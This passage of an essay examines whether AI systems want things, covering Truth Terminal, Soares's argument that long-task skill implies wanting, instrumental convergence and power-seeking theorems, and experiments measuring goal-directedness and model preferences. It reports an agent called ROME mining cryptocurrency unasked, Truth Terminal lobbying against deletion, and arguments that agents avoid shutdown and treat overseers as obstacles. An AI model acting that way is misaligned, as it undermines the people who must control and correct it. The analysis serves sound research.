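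The way chatbots run also gives a reason not to take the bot's statements literally. Shanahan and Singler (2024) point out in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* that chatbots of early 2024 did no computation between one reply and the next user message. If Truth Terminal worked the same way, its line about being sad when Ayrey turned it off can't have described anything it experienced while it was off.

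It also takes very little prompting to get a model to express a longing. Shanahan told Claude that no one would see if it whispered, and asked for a story about its situation. Claude wrote one about an AI called Charlie that longs to talk to humans more freely.

### When a role has the same effects as a want

Shanahan and colleagues raise the main objection to their own view, which is that once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, the distinction between playing a character who acts for itself and really acting for itself becomes "a little moot". A person tricked into sending money to a real account won't be consoled to learn that the chatbot was only playing a role.

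If a system keeps acting out a role across many situations and despite obstacles, it wants things in the behaviourist sense, whatever the explanation. It also wants them in the interpretive sense if the role is the best way to predict what it does next. The role-play view would then explain where the want came from, much as the sentence in Isabella's memory did.

Truth Terminal kept up some parts of its role much better than others. It wrote about goatse for months, to fans, investors and hecklers. Its talk of not wanting to be deleted also had an effect. Ayrey told CIP that the bot had persuaded him, through its humour, to act on its behalf, and he gave it a public platform and later a foundation. One would expect roughly these effects if it wanted to continue, though they depended on a sympathetic human.

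The case that it wanted money is weak. Its only known way of getting money was to post, and it barely used that method between the grant and the arrival of GOAT. It once posted about a token because another account had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. More recently, Dodge reports, it has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, which is strange for a system that asked for financial security. A tendency to go along with whoever is talking to it would explain both the request and the offer.

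### What a stated want is worth as evidence

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show through their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they express in answer to general questions with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios. Truth Terminal's wish list is a stated preference, so its value as evidence depends on how well such statements predict what models do.

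*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* compared models' stated preferences with how they moved around a virtual environment and which conversation topics they selected. The two were reliably correlated, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. A model's stated preference is therefore some evidence of what it will choose, at least when the choice is simple and immediate.

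The result also depends on how researchers ask. Most earlier tests forced models to pick one of two options, even if they had no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let them stay neutral. When models could stay neutral in the abstract questions, the preferences they still stated were much closer to their forced choices in concrete scenarios. When they could stay neutral in the scenarios, many kept answering that it depended or that the options were equal, and the correlation between stated preferences and scenario choices fell to around zero or below. Some of the preferences in the earlier tests may therefore have come from the answer format.

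*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) infers the preferences of 20 leading models from their choices rather than their statements. The models came from ten providers, and each had to carry out the task it chose. They had similar tastes, in that they favoured explaining concepts, troubleshooting and well-written questions, and avoided obscenity. Truth Terminal's tastes were nearly the reverse, as one would expect if training largely determines them. But choosing between two tasks is much easier than pursuing something through refusals and delays, so these results don't show that the models want things in the behaviourist sense.

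Nobody seems to have tested Truth Terminal in this way, and some of its statements about itself were false. In one post, it described a dream in which it was a machine learning model stuck in a loop, then said it was "very grateful to be human".

Newer agents make similar statements about money. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) analyses posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and sorts about 18% of the material under a theme of trading, minting tokens and seeking profit. One agent wrote, "I want to be the first agent to pay my own server bills". The web now contains many stories about AI millionaires, including Truth Terminal's, so a model could easily produce that sentence without any tendency to look for customers. A record of the agent looking for work, being turned down and trying somewhere else would be far stronger evidence of that tendency.

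### Income from an audience

Truth Terminal made money without selling anything in the ordinary sense. The closest thing it had to a product was its mentions of coins. According to the reconstruction, the price of a coin called Russell rose by 30% within hours of Truth Terminal briefly endorsing it on 21 October 2024. The people who sent it tokens were in effect paying in advance for advertising they might never get.

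The break-even condition is hard to apply to this kind of income. The $50,000 grant probably covered the computing for a long time, since a model of that size is fairly cheap to run just to write posts. But a grant is a single payment, so one can't calculate an expected weekly revenue from it. The tokens were worth only what someone would pay for them, and selling many at once would have lowered the price. The condition also leaves out the hours Ayrey spent choosing branches, filtering posts and guarding the wallet, without which there might have been no income.

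Truth Terminal's audience came partly from Andreessen's attention. The Information reports that the account had only a few dozen followers when he found it. By late October it had 113,000. Many of them presumably came for the story of an AI succeeding on its own, and Blockworks suggests that investors picked GOAT from among millions of memecoins because AI agents had spent months creating the joke behind it. Truth Terminal's backers were paying for a novelty, and a second bot with the same jokes would have had much less to offer them. By contrast, a restaurant that needs its menu in English will pay for a good translation whether a person or a machine produced it, and will pay again when the menu changes.

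## The argument that skill at long tasks brings wanting with it

Truth Terminal asked for money and then did very little to get it. Language models in general seemed similar in 2023. They were poor at long projects and didn't act as though they wanted much. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that year that these were more or less the same fact. If he is right, AI systems will come to want things as they get better at long work, even if nobody tries to make them want anything.

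### Soares's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Long tasks in the real world throw up obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. To finish such tasks reliably, a system has to keep finding new routes to the same outcome. If each obstacle sent it off after a different target, it would rarely reach the one it started with.
3. Doing this reliably amounts to wanting the outcome in the behaviourist sense.
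4. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks wants things in the behaviourist sense.

Soares illustrates the third premise with a blender, an example he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if someone filled it with oranges and it spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, without claiming to know anything about its insides.

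The third premise is a definition, and Soares admits that the whole argument feels almost tautological to him. Most of its substance is in the first two premises. If a month-long project brings one surprise a day, and each surprise can take three forms, a plan written in advance to cover every case would need 3³⁰ branches, or about 200 trillion. Soares gives the example of a biologist, whose results may change both the next experiment and the theory behind all the experiments. Something has to interpret each result as it comes in and work out what to do next.

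Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system may end up wanting a different outcome from the one its developers trained it for or asked for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and for a long time an observer might have thought that humans wanted descendants. Then humans invented birth control, which showed that they had been pursuing other things, such as good meals and the admiration of friends. If an AI system is similar, people who notice and try to switch it off become another obstacle for it to get around.

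One reader doubted that attentive observers would ever have been fooled, since people were already writing down contraceptive recipes nearly 4,000 years ago. This makes the comparison more hopeful, because developers who watch a system closely may be able to see the mismatch long before it matters.

### Answering questions about means

Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI risk, objected that a system can be very good at answering "which action would most increase X?" without wanting X. One can test this by asking it about Y instead. Suppose a model gives excellent advice on making the menu business profitable. If it gives equally good advice on translating as many menus as possible for free, it is skilled at working out which actions lead to which results, and there is no reason to say it wants either outcome.

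Soares answered a similar point by arguing that a pure adviser can't hand over a complete plan for a long project, because the plan would be too big. It could only advise people to keep consulting it as events unfold, and its judgement would then be steering the project. Others in the discussion replied that this changes little, because people can ask the same question every morning, and a system that answers it well 30 times need not want things any more than one that answers it once.

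I think much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear which system is under discussion.

A model and its scaffold may together want something even if the model alone wants nothing. If a scaffold prompts the model every morning for what would most increase profit, and then carries out the answer, the system will bring about profit despite many obstacles. One commenter compared the model to a calculator inside a larger machine that can pursue a goal even though the calculator doesn't.

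Another reader brought up chess programs, which plan well but do nothing if their opponent tips over the board. Soares had already granted that such a program wants checkmate in a limited way, since it reaches checkmate however the opponent moves. Both descriptions are correct, because the program can handle any legal move but no other obstacle. Asking whether it wants to win therefore makes little sense without specifying the obstacles.

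### Long work without a lasting goal

Soares's examples of long tasks included large engineering projects and a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. Christiano thought foreshadowing was a poor example because a writer, human or machine, can decide how the story ends, make a note of it, and then plant hints in the earlier chapters. Each step is fairly short, and the note keeps the hints consistent with the ending.

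One commenter predicted that AI systems would write such books without any general goal that carried over between situations. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. The commenter was 85% confident that, if this happened, systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. But the commenter couldn't say how to measure "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept, and without such a measure a prize-winning AI novel would not settle the argument.

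Developers could also train a system for long projects by rating short stretches of its work. In a six-month project, for example, a person might rate each hour of the model's work by how much it seems to help. Training on those ratings might produce a model that aims to get the rater's approval, not to make the project succeed. It is unclear whether such a model could do as well as one trained on final results, as the commenter who proposed this accepted. But training on final results is slow when each one takes six months to arrive.

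The same commenter pointed out that companies achieve long-term aims through employees who think only about this week's work. The reply was that people throughout a company want things, because employees want to satisfy their managers, who want to satisfy their own managers.

### Wanting whatever the prompt asks for

Christiano's more serious complaint was that Soares's definition is too easy to satisfy. Language models in 2023 could already suggest ways around obstacles when someone asked them how to reach an outcome, and with the right tools they often reached it. If that is wanting, people can change what the system wants by typing a different prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on a stronger kind of wanting, which people can't control or discover by testing. Christiano accused Soares of switching from one meaning to the other.

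A defender of Soares replied that a system that wants what its prompt says still wants it. On this view, we should first ask whether skill at long tasks goes with wanting, and then whether people can see and control the wants. The defender agreed that controllable wants would be very good news. Wanting also comes in degrees, as Soares wrote, so a model with a prompt and a scaffold can want things more than a bare model does but still much less than a person does.

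This defence works, but it makes the conclusion much less alarming. The menu agent that switches from email to text messages to get its bill paid wants payment in the behaviourist sense, and its owner can end that want by deleting a line of text. Someone on Christiano's side, who argued that prompts keep wants under control, conceded that this would stop being true if most of an agent's skill came from reinforcement learning. Christiano himself expected a system that earns high reward in many different settings to be especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. He thought this tendency would grow with competence in general and had little to do with the length of tasks.

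### Why so many goals lead to money

Whatever an agent wants, money will often help. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Money would buy it chess books and lessons, so it develops the subgoal of getting money. Because it values only chess, it has no objection to robbing a bank to get that money.

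Omohundro calls such subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to do it. Bostrom calls the idea instrumental convergence. Some things make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources.

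Even a modest goal can lead an agent to want more resources. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, becoming slightly more certain each time. But this holds only if the agent gives up nothing that matters to it in getting the extra resources. Bostrom also says that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources may often find that it isn't worth the effort.

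Today's agents are usually in that position. If the menu agent pays for its own model calls, checking the same translation a tenth time costs money and finds almost nothing. An agent assigned to translate one menu by Friday, on a computer its owner pays for, has no use for another $500. Earning money becomes a useful subgoal when the job is open-ended or the agent has its own bills to pay.

### A small decision tree

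Suppose that the menu agent has $20 and two possible first moves:

- Spend the $20 tonight on stock photographs, at a sale price that ends at midnight.
- Keep the $20 until Monday, and then buy either a better dictionary or an advertisement.

An outsider who doesn't know the agent's goal can still say something about which move is more likely. Let the three purchases be worth 10, 5 and 1 to the agent, in an unknown order, and suppose that waiting until Monday costs it nothing. There are six possible orders:

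| Photographs | Dictionary | Advertisement | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | Spend |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | Spend |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | Keep |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | Keep |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | Keep |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | Keep |

Keeping the money is best in four of the six cases. The agents in those cases keep it because they can then choose between two purchases, while spending it now allows only one. None of them values money for its own sake.

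The average value of each move gives a similar result. Let each purchase be worth a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The photographs are then worth 1/2 on average. An agent that waits can take the better of the other two purchases, *B* and *C*. The chance that both are worth less than *x* is *x*², which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(B, C)] = \int_0^1 x \cdot 2x\,dx = \frac{2}{3}$$

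If the sale went on until Monday, waiting would keep all three purchases available, and the average would rise to 3/4. The advantage disappears if waiting is expensive enough. An agent that knows it needs photographs should just buy them, because the tree's odds are useful only to someone who doesn't know the goal.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward over time.

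They define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions *R*:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *V\** is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from *s*, and γ discounts later rewards, as it does in Q-learning. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the menu agent's tree, if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 once it has bought the photographs and 2/3 while it still has the money.

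The theorem applies when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, plus some more. In the tree, an agent that spends tonight has one possible purchase, which matches either of the two open to an agent that waits. If the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, as the table does with 10, 5 and 1, the action that leads to more options is optimal for at least half of the resulting reward functions. When the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, this favours moving towards larger sets of final states.

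Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour avoiding being switched off, because that state has only one future. Something similar could hold for an agent that pays for its own server, because it stops running when it runs out of money. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up paper, showed that the fraction of reward functions favouring a larger set of outcomes over a smaller one grows with the number of copies of the smaller set that the larger one contains. In a small example, the fraction was at least three-quarters. The paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man, the video-game character, to die immediately.

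The proof concerns agents that act optimally, which no language model does. It also counts reward functions by shuffling them, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose, and training may produce aims that differ from those rewards. Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend the theory to policies that real systems learn, and they made no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

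### Doubts about convergence

The tree's result depends on how one counts outcomes. In the tree, buying the photographs is a single outcome. But the agent could use the photographs to make five kinds of illustrated menu. If each kind is a separate outcome, spending leads to five outcomes and waiting leads to two, so spending is best in five-sevenths of the shuffled cases, even though nothing about the shop has changed.

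Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a related conclusion. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and an agent deciding how to spend $20 is very far from that.

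The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He finds that it would have some tendencies, such as preferring choices that leave less to chance and keeping its present desires. But he argues that it is no more likely than not to make choices that bring it more resources, help it survive or make it more intelligent. One critic replied that his models contain no actions that resemble gathering resources, and that any model with a single choice misses the point because money is useful for later choices.

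Gallow's result seems right for desires picked at random, because most of those would be bizarre. An agent might want there to be an odd number of pigeons in Lisbon, and money would hardly help with that. The goals people give to agents are much less varied, and many involve things that are for sale. Money is therefore more useful to real agents than to agents with random desires, but this follows from a fact about human economies rather than a theorem about goals.

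Even when money would plainly help an agent reach its goals, the agent may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026) draws this distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks only because it has a single goal and nothing to hold it back.

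Thorstad argues that language models are unlike that robot. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. But stated preferences like this are only moderate evidence of what a model does with real tools. An agent that refuses to rob a bank might still pester customers, overcharge them or take on work it can't finish.

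Thorstad also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. In the same way, an agent trained on many tasks in which earning money helped might keep earning when there was nothing left to buy. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely in systems trained on a broad range of text, because any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. But being able to explain a mistake doesn't always prevent it. Many people can explain why they should quit smoking and still fail to quit.

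### What agents that finish long tasks show

AI agents now often produce working code on software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, even when tests fail, packages are missing and they have to abandon their first design. This is what one would expect from Soares's first two premises, and by his definition these agents want working code more strongly than the models of 2023 wanted anything.

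Christiano could accept all of that. He had already argued in 2023 that AI systems were getting better at long tasks, and that people who expected wants to come with this skill should be changing their minds. He and Soares differ over what happens when a person replaces the goal. If someone changes the instructions halfway through a day-long job, an agent that wants only what its prompt specifies will drop the old goal. An agent with a goal of its own might keep working towards the old one, perhaps without mentioning it. Either agent could finish the job if the instructions stayed the same, so experiments that measure goal pursuit have to create such conflicts on purpose.

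Day-long coding jobs also reveal little about whether agents want money. The user normally pays for the computing, the job has a clear end, and extra cash would not make the tests pass. An agent that ignores money under those conditions might behave differently if it had to pay for its own server. ROME, an agent that mined cryptocurrency without being asked, is a possible exception. Agents that run shops for months are a better test, because they need money to buy stock and their customers keep asking for discounts.

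## Experiments that measure whether an AI agent pursues a goal

An agent can reach a goal by luck or habit without pursuing it, or pursue a goal and fail because it lacks the ability. To tell whether an agent was pursuing a goal, researchers mostly use very simple settings, where they can calculate the best move at every step.

### Walking to a goal square

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, instructed a language model to move to a goal square in a grid of open cells and walls. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI lets anyone download. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned about it, and chose up, down, left or right. The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from no walls to a maze with no loops.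 They made ten grids for each combination and ran the agent ten times on each grid.

In grids without walls, all of the agent's moves were on a shortest route to the goal, compared with 67% in the densest mazes. This drop could easily come from limited ability, so it is weak evidence about whether the agent was pursuing the goal. A better test was to mirror each grid, rotate it, transpose it, or swap the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, which suggests that the agent was not relying on a habit such as heading down and to the right. It reached the same outcome from many starting points, as wanting in the behaviourist sense requires.

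The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, so it could pursue an instrumental goal. When they removed the door but left the useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference for keys or for turning one way would have done so in about half.

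Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games. Thorstad thought that systems trained on a broad range of text were unlikely to hoard keys, but that breadth may have caused mild hoarding here. The menu agent might similarly pay for a logo because new companies usually have one.

The goal never changed during a run, so these experiments can't settle the disagreement between Soares and Christiano about what an agent does when someone replaces its goal.

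### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Counting good moves overrates an agent that moves at random, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by measuring how much better a suspected goal predicts the agent's behaviour than random guessing does. It uses Dennett's interpretive sense of wanting.

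First, they write the suspected goal as a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number. For every level of success an agent could have, they then work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent except that it pursues *U* with that much success. Finally, they pick whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the agent actually does. In slightly simplified notation, the score is

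$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat{\pi} \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \hat{\pi}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the agent's real behaviour, Π with the subscript *U* is the set of predicted behaviours, and π̂ is one of them. The agent takes action *a* in situation *s* at step *t*, and |*A*| is the number of actions available. The first logarithm is higher when the goal predicts the action well, and the second is the value for a random guess.

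Suppose the menu agent repeatedly has to choose between two customers, one who will pay and one who won't, and chooses the one who will pay 90% of the time. The best prediction gives the two choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while a random guess gives each 0.5. The score per choice is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$$

Scores are in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. For each choice between two options, an agent that flips a coin scores 0, one that chooses correctly 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always chooses correctly scores 0.69, the maximum. Ten choices at 90% accuracy add up to about 3.7 nats. An agent pursuing payment would be about 40 times as likely as one flipping a coin to produce a typical record of that length.

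An agent that avoids the paying customer 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because *U* predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance.

They also found that scores depend on how hard the goal is to reach. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, they widened the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching it fell, even though the agent behaved optimally each time, because more routes would have reached the goal by chance.

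One of their theorems makes it harder to test whether agents want money. Suppose the menu agent can affect its owner's holiday only through the balance of a bank account. If any utility function over the balance or the holiday is allowed, the agent will score at least as high for the balance as for the holiday, so the scores can't show which it ultimately wants. To find out, a researcher would have to offer another way to get the holiday, such as a free flight, and see whether the agent still cared about the balance.

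The measure is also hard to apply outside small grids, because it requires running many alternative behaviours in the same environment. The score depends heavily on which outcomes are chosen, since any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. Researchers therefore have to score a language model on something its text brings about rather than on the text itself.

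### Lack of ability or lack of effort

If the menu agent chooses the paying customer only 60% of the time, it may simply be bad at judging who will pay. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

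*R* is how well the task turns out. The three versions are the model's actual result, the result of acting at random, and the best result its abilities would allow. If random stacking produces a 15 cm tower and the model is able to build an 18 cm one, it scores two-thirds for building a 17 cm tower. A clumsy model still scores 1 if it does as well as it can.

The difficult part is estimating how well the model could do. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked. Each reading had a typical error of about 10%, so averaging several gave a better estimate. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks it would choose for the tower if it measured them that carefully.

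All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it continued without them and built a worse tower as a result. Long prompts didn't explain most of this gap. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation.

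Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, even in a task where one action in five went wrong at random and the scaffold sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, including one where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities is partly a stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it didn't use its abilities fully.

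A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals, because the test covers only the assigned goal. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking a tenth measurement. If so, the trained disposition overrode the assigned goal. The models are also several generations old, and current agents that work on software for a day at a time may well take more care.

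The method depends on testing each ability separately, which isn't always easy. Arghal and colleagues also tried grids in which most cells stayed hidden until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1 both retraced their steps unnecessarily and headed for dead ends they had already seen. Both models reasoned almost entirely about the next move and rarely about past ones. The researchers could not easily tell whether these mistakes came from poor ability or weak pursuit of the goal, so they left these grids out of the main study.

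### Reading a map from the model's activity

An agent that walks into a dead end may still be pursuing its goal if it is wrong about where the goal is. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to read the agent's picture of the grid from its internal activity. They recorded activity at three layers of the network and trained a probe, a small separate network, to use that activity to predict whether each cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

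The best probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, and up to 76% on some grids. It usually marked a small patch around the goal rather than just the goal's square. Its single best guess for the goal's location was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest grids. It showed walls much less clearly. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, got 39% where the better one got 76%, so the information was there but not in an easily readable form.

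Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the agent's mistakes came from an imprecise picture of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Some wrong moves will match a blurred map by chance, since there are only four directions and often more than one good move. In the densest mazes, where chance matches should be rarer, the figure was 37%. The decoded map was also a slightly worse guide to the agent's moves overall, with 83% of them optimal on that map and 87% on the real grid. It was a better guide only when the researchers counted a move as correct if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal.

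To test whether the agent plans ahead, a second probe predicted its next ten moves all at once. The probe got the first move right 42% of the time using the model's activity from just before its written reasoning, and 66% using activity from after it, compared with 25% for guessing. But for sequences of five moves or more, the earlier activity gave better predictions. With it, the probe got the first five moves all correct in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The map was also harder to read from the model's activity after the reasoning. The agent seems to start with a rough idea of the whole route and end up with a more precise idea of its next step.

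A network may not use the information that can be read from it. In Anthropic's rhyming experiment, suppressing the representation of "rabbit" changed the end of the line. Arghal and colleagues similarly replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect.

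Even a map that the model used would be evidence of a belief, not a want, because an agent told to avoid the goal square would also need to know where the square was. A more direct way to look for a functional want would be to give the same model that instruction and check which parts of its activity changed.

### Whether a model's choices fit one scale

A grid contains one goal, and a person put it there. To find out whether models have preferences that nobody assigned, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then tested whether a single scale of value could account for the answers. In their model, each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency, and the probability of choosing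 *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ turns the gap between the two values into a probability. If the gap is 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. The largest models preferred *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three options. Probes could also predict an outcome's value from a model's internal activity. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated value more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

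Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. *AI Revealed Preferences*, in which models had to carry out the tasks they chose, independently supports the trend towards consistency, since more capable models made fewer circular choices. Part of this trend may come from weak models that tend to pick whichever option comes first. When the researchers left out models with a strong bias of this kind, the trend weakened for questions and was no longer statistically significant for work tasks.

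An apparently consistent scale may also combine several rankings. Suppose a model sometimes ranks three customers *A*, *B*, *C*, sometimes *B*, *C*, *A*, and sometimes *C*, *A*, *B*, each a third of the time. It will then choose *A* over *B*, *B* over *C*, and *C* over *A*, each two-thirds of the time. These choices are circular, although each ranking is consistent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven openly available models and found that noise around a single ranking could not explain their circular choices. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

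But these rankings may not be rival sets of values. It took about four rankings to account for DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about which isotope has the longer half-life, a question with one correct answer. Different ways of guessing might produce the same pattern. For some models, a single ranking was also enough to account for the answers on some subjects, such as Gemma 4 31B's answers about whom a runaway car should hit.

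A model's preferences also depend partly on context. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no setting at all. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about 2.5 times as high in one setting as in another. A model that ranks curing a disease above receiving $100 will probably do so in any setting, but a precise exchange rate measured in one setting, such as ten lives for one, may not hold in another.

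### Preferences that don't work as incentives

If a model wants one outcome more than another, it should presumably work harder to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first reproduced the consistent rankings, which predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, technical failure reports and translations, supposedly for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that was either high or low in that model's own ranking.

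The outcome on offer made no clear difference to the quality of the work. The judges, also language models, didn't know which outcome was on offer, and they preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51% of the time, about what chance would give. When the model was simply urged to do well, judges preferred its work 77% of the time, which shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect the improvement.

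Choosing an outcome when asked and working towards it seem to be largely separate tendencies. This seems more likely than that the models ignored the prize or didn't believe in it, because the quality of their work fell when winning would pay for something harmful. If the tendencies are separate, promising the menu agent a donation to its favourite charity would be a poor way to get better translations. Telling it that the translations matter would probably help more.

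### How much depends on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no test of this kind can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or to stop another mouse from getting it. Its behaviour fits all of these, and the observer decides which one to test. The observer also decides what counts as a different outcome. If every path leads into a black hole, the observer can count one outcome or several equally good ones, and whether the mouse seems to have a goal depends on that choice.

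Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't remove the problem. Two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different inner workings, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal can also depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow may have no representation of cheese. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. Their probes did no better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned.

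The experiment is the weakest part of the case. The probe may have failed because it was a bad probe, as the researchers accept, and it tested the model's weights rather than its activity. Arghal and colleagues probed activity while the model was working on a particular grid, and they did find something.

The point about descriptions is correct, but it is a weaker objection than it seems. Someone has to choose which goal to test, but the agent's behaviour then determines the result. An agent that chooses the paying customer 90% of the time scores 0.37 whoever does the calculation. Rival descriptions also predict different behaviour in some situations, which can be tested. Putting a yellow sponge in the maze can help show whether the mouse wants cheese or something yellow. Similarly, one can offer the menu agent a customer who will sign anything but never pay, to see whether it wants payment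 or just a completed invoice. No series of tests rules out every rival description, but the same is true of tests on people.

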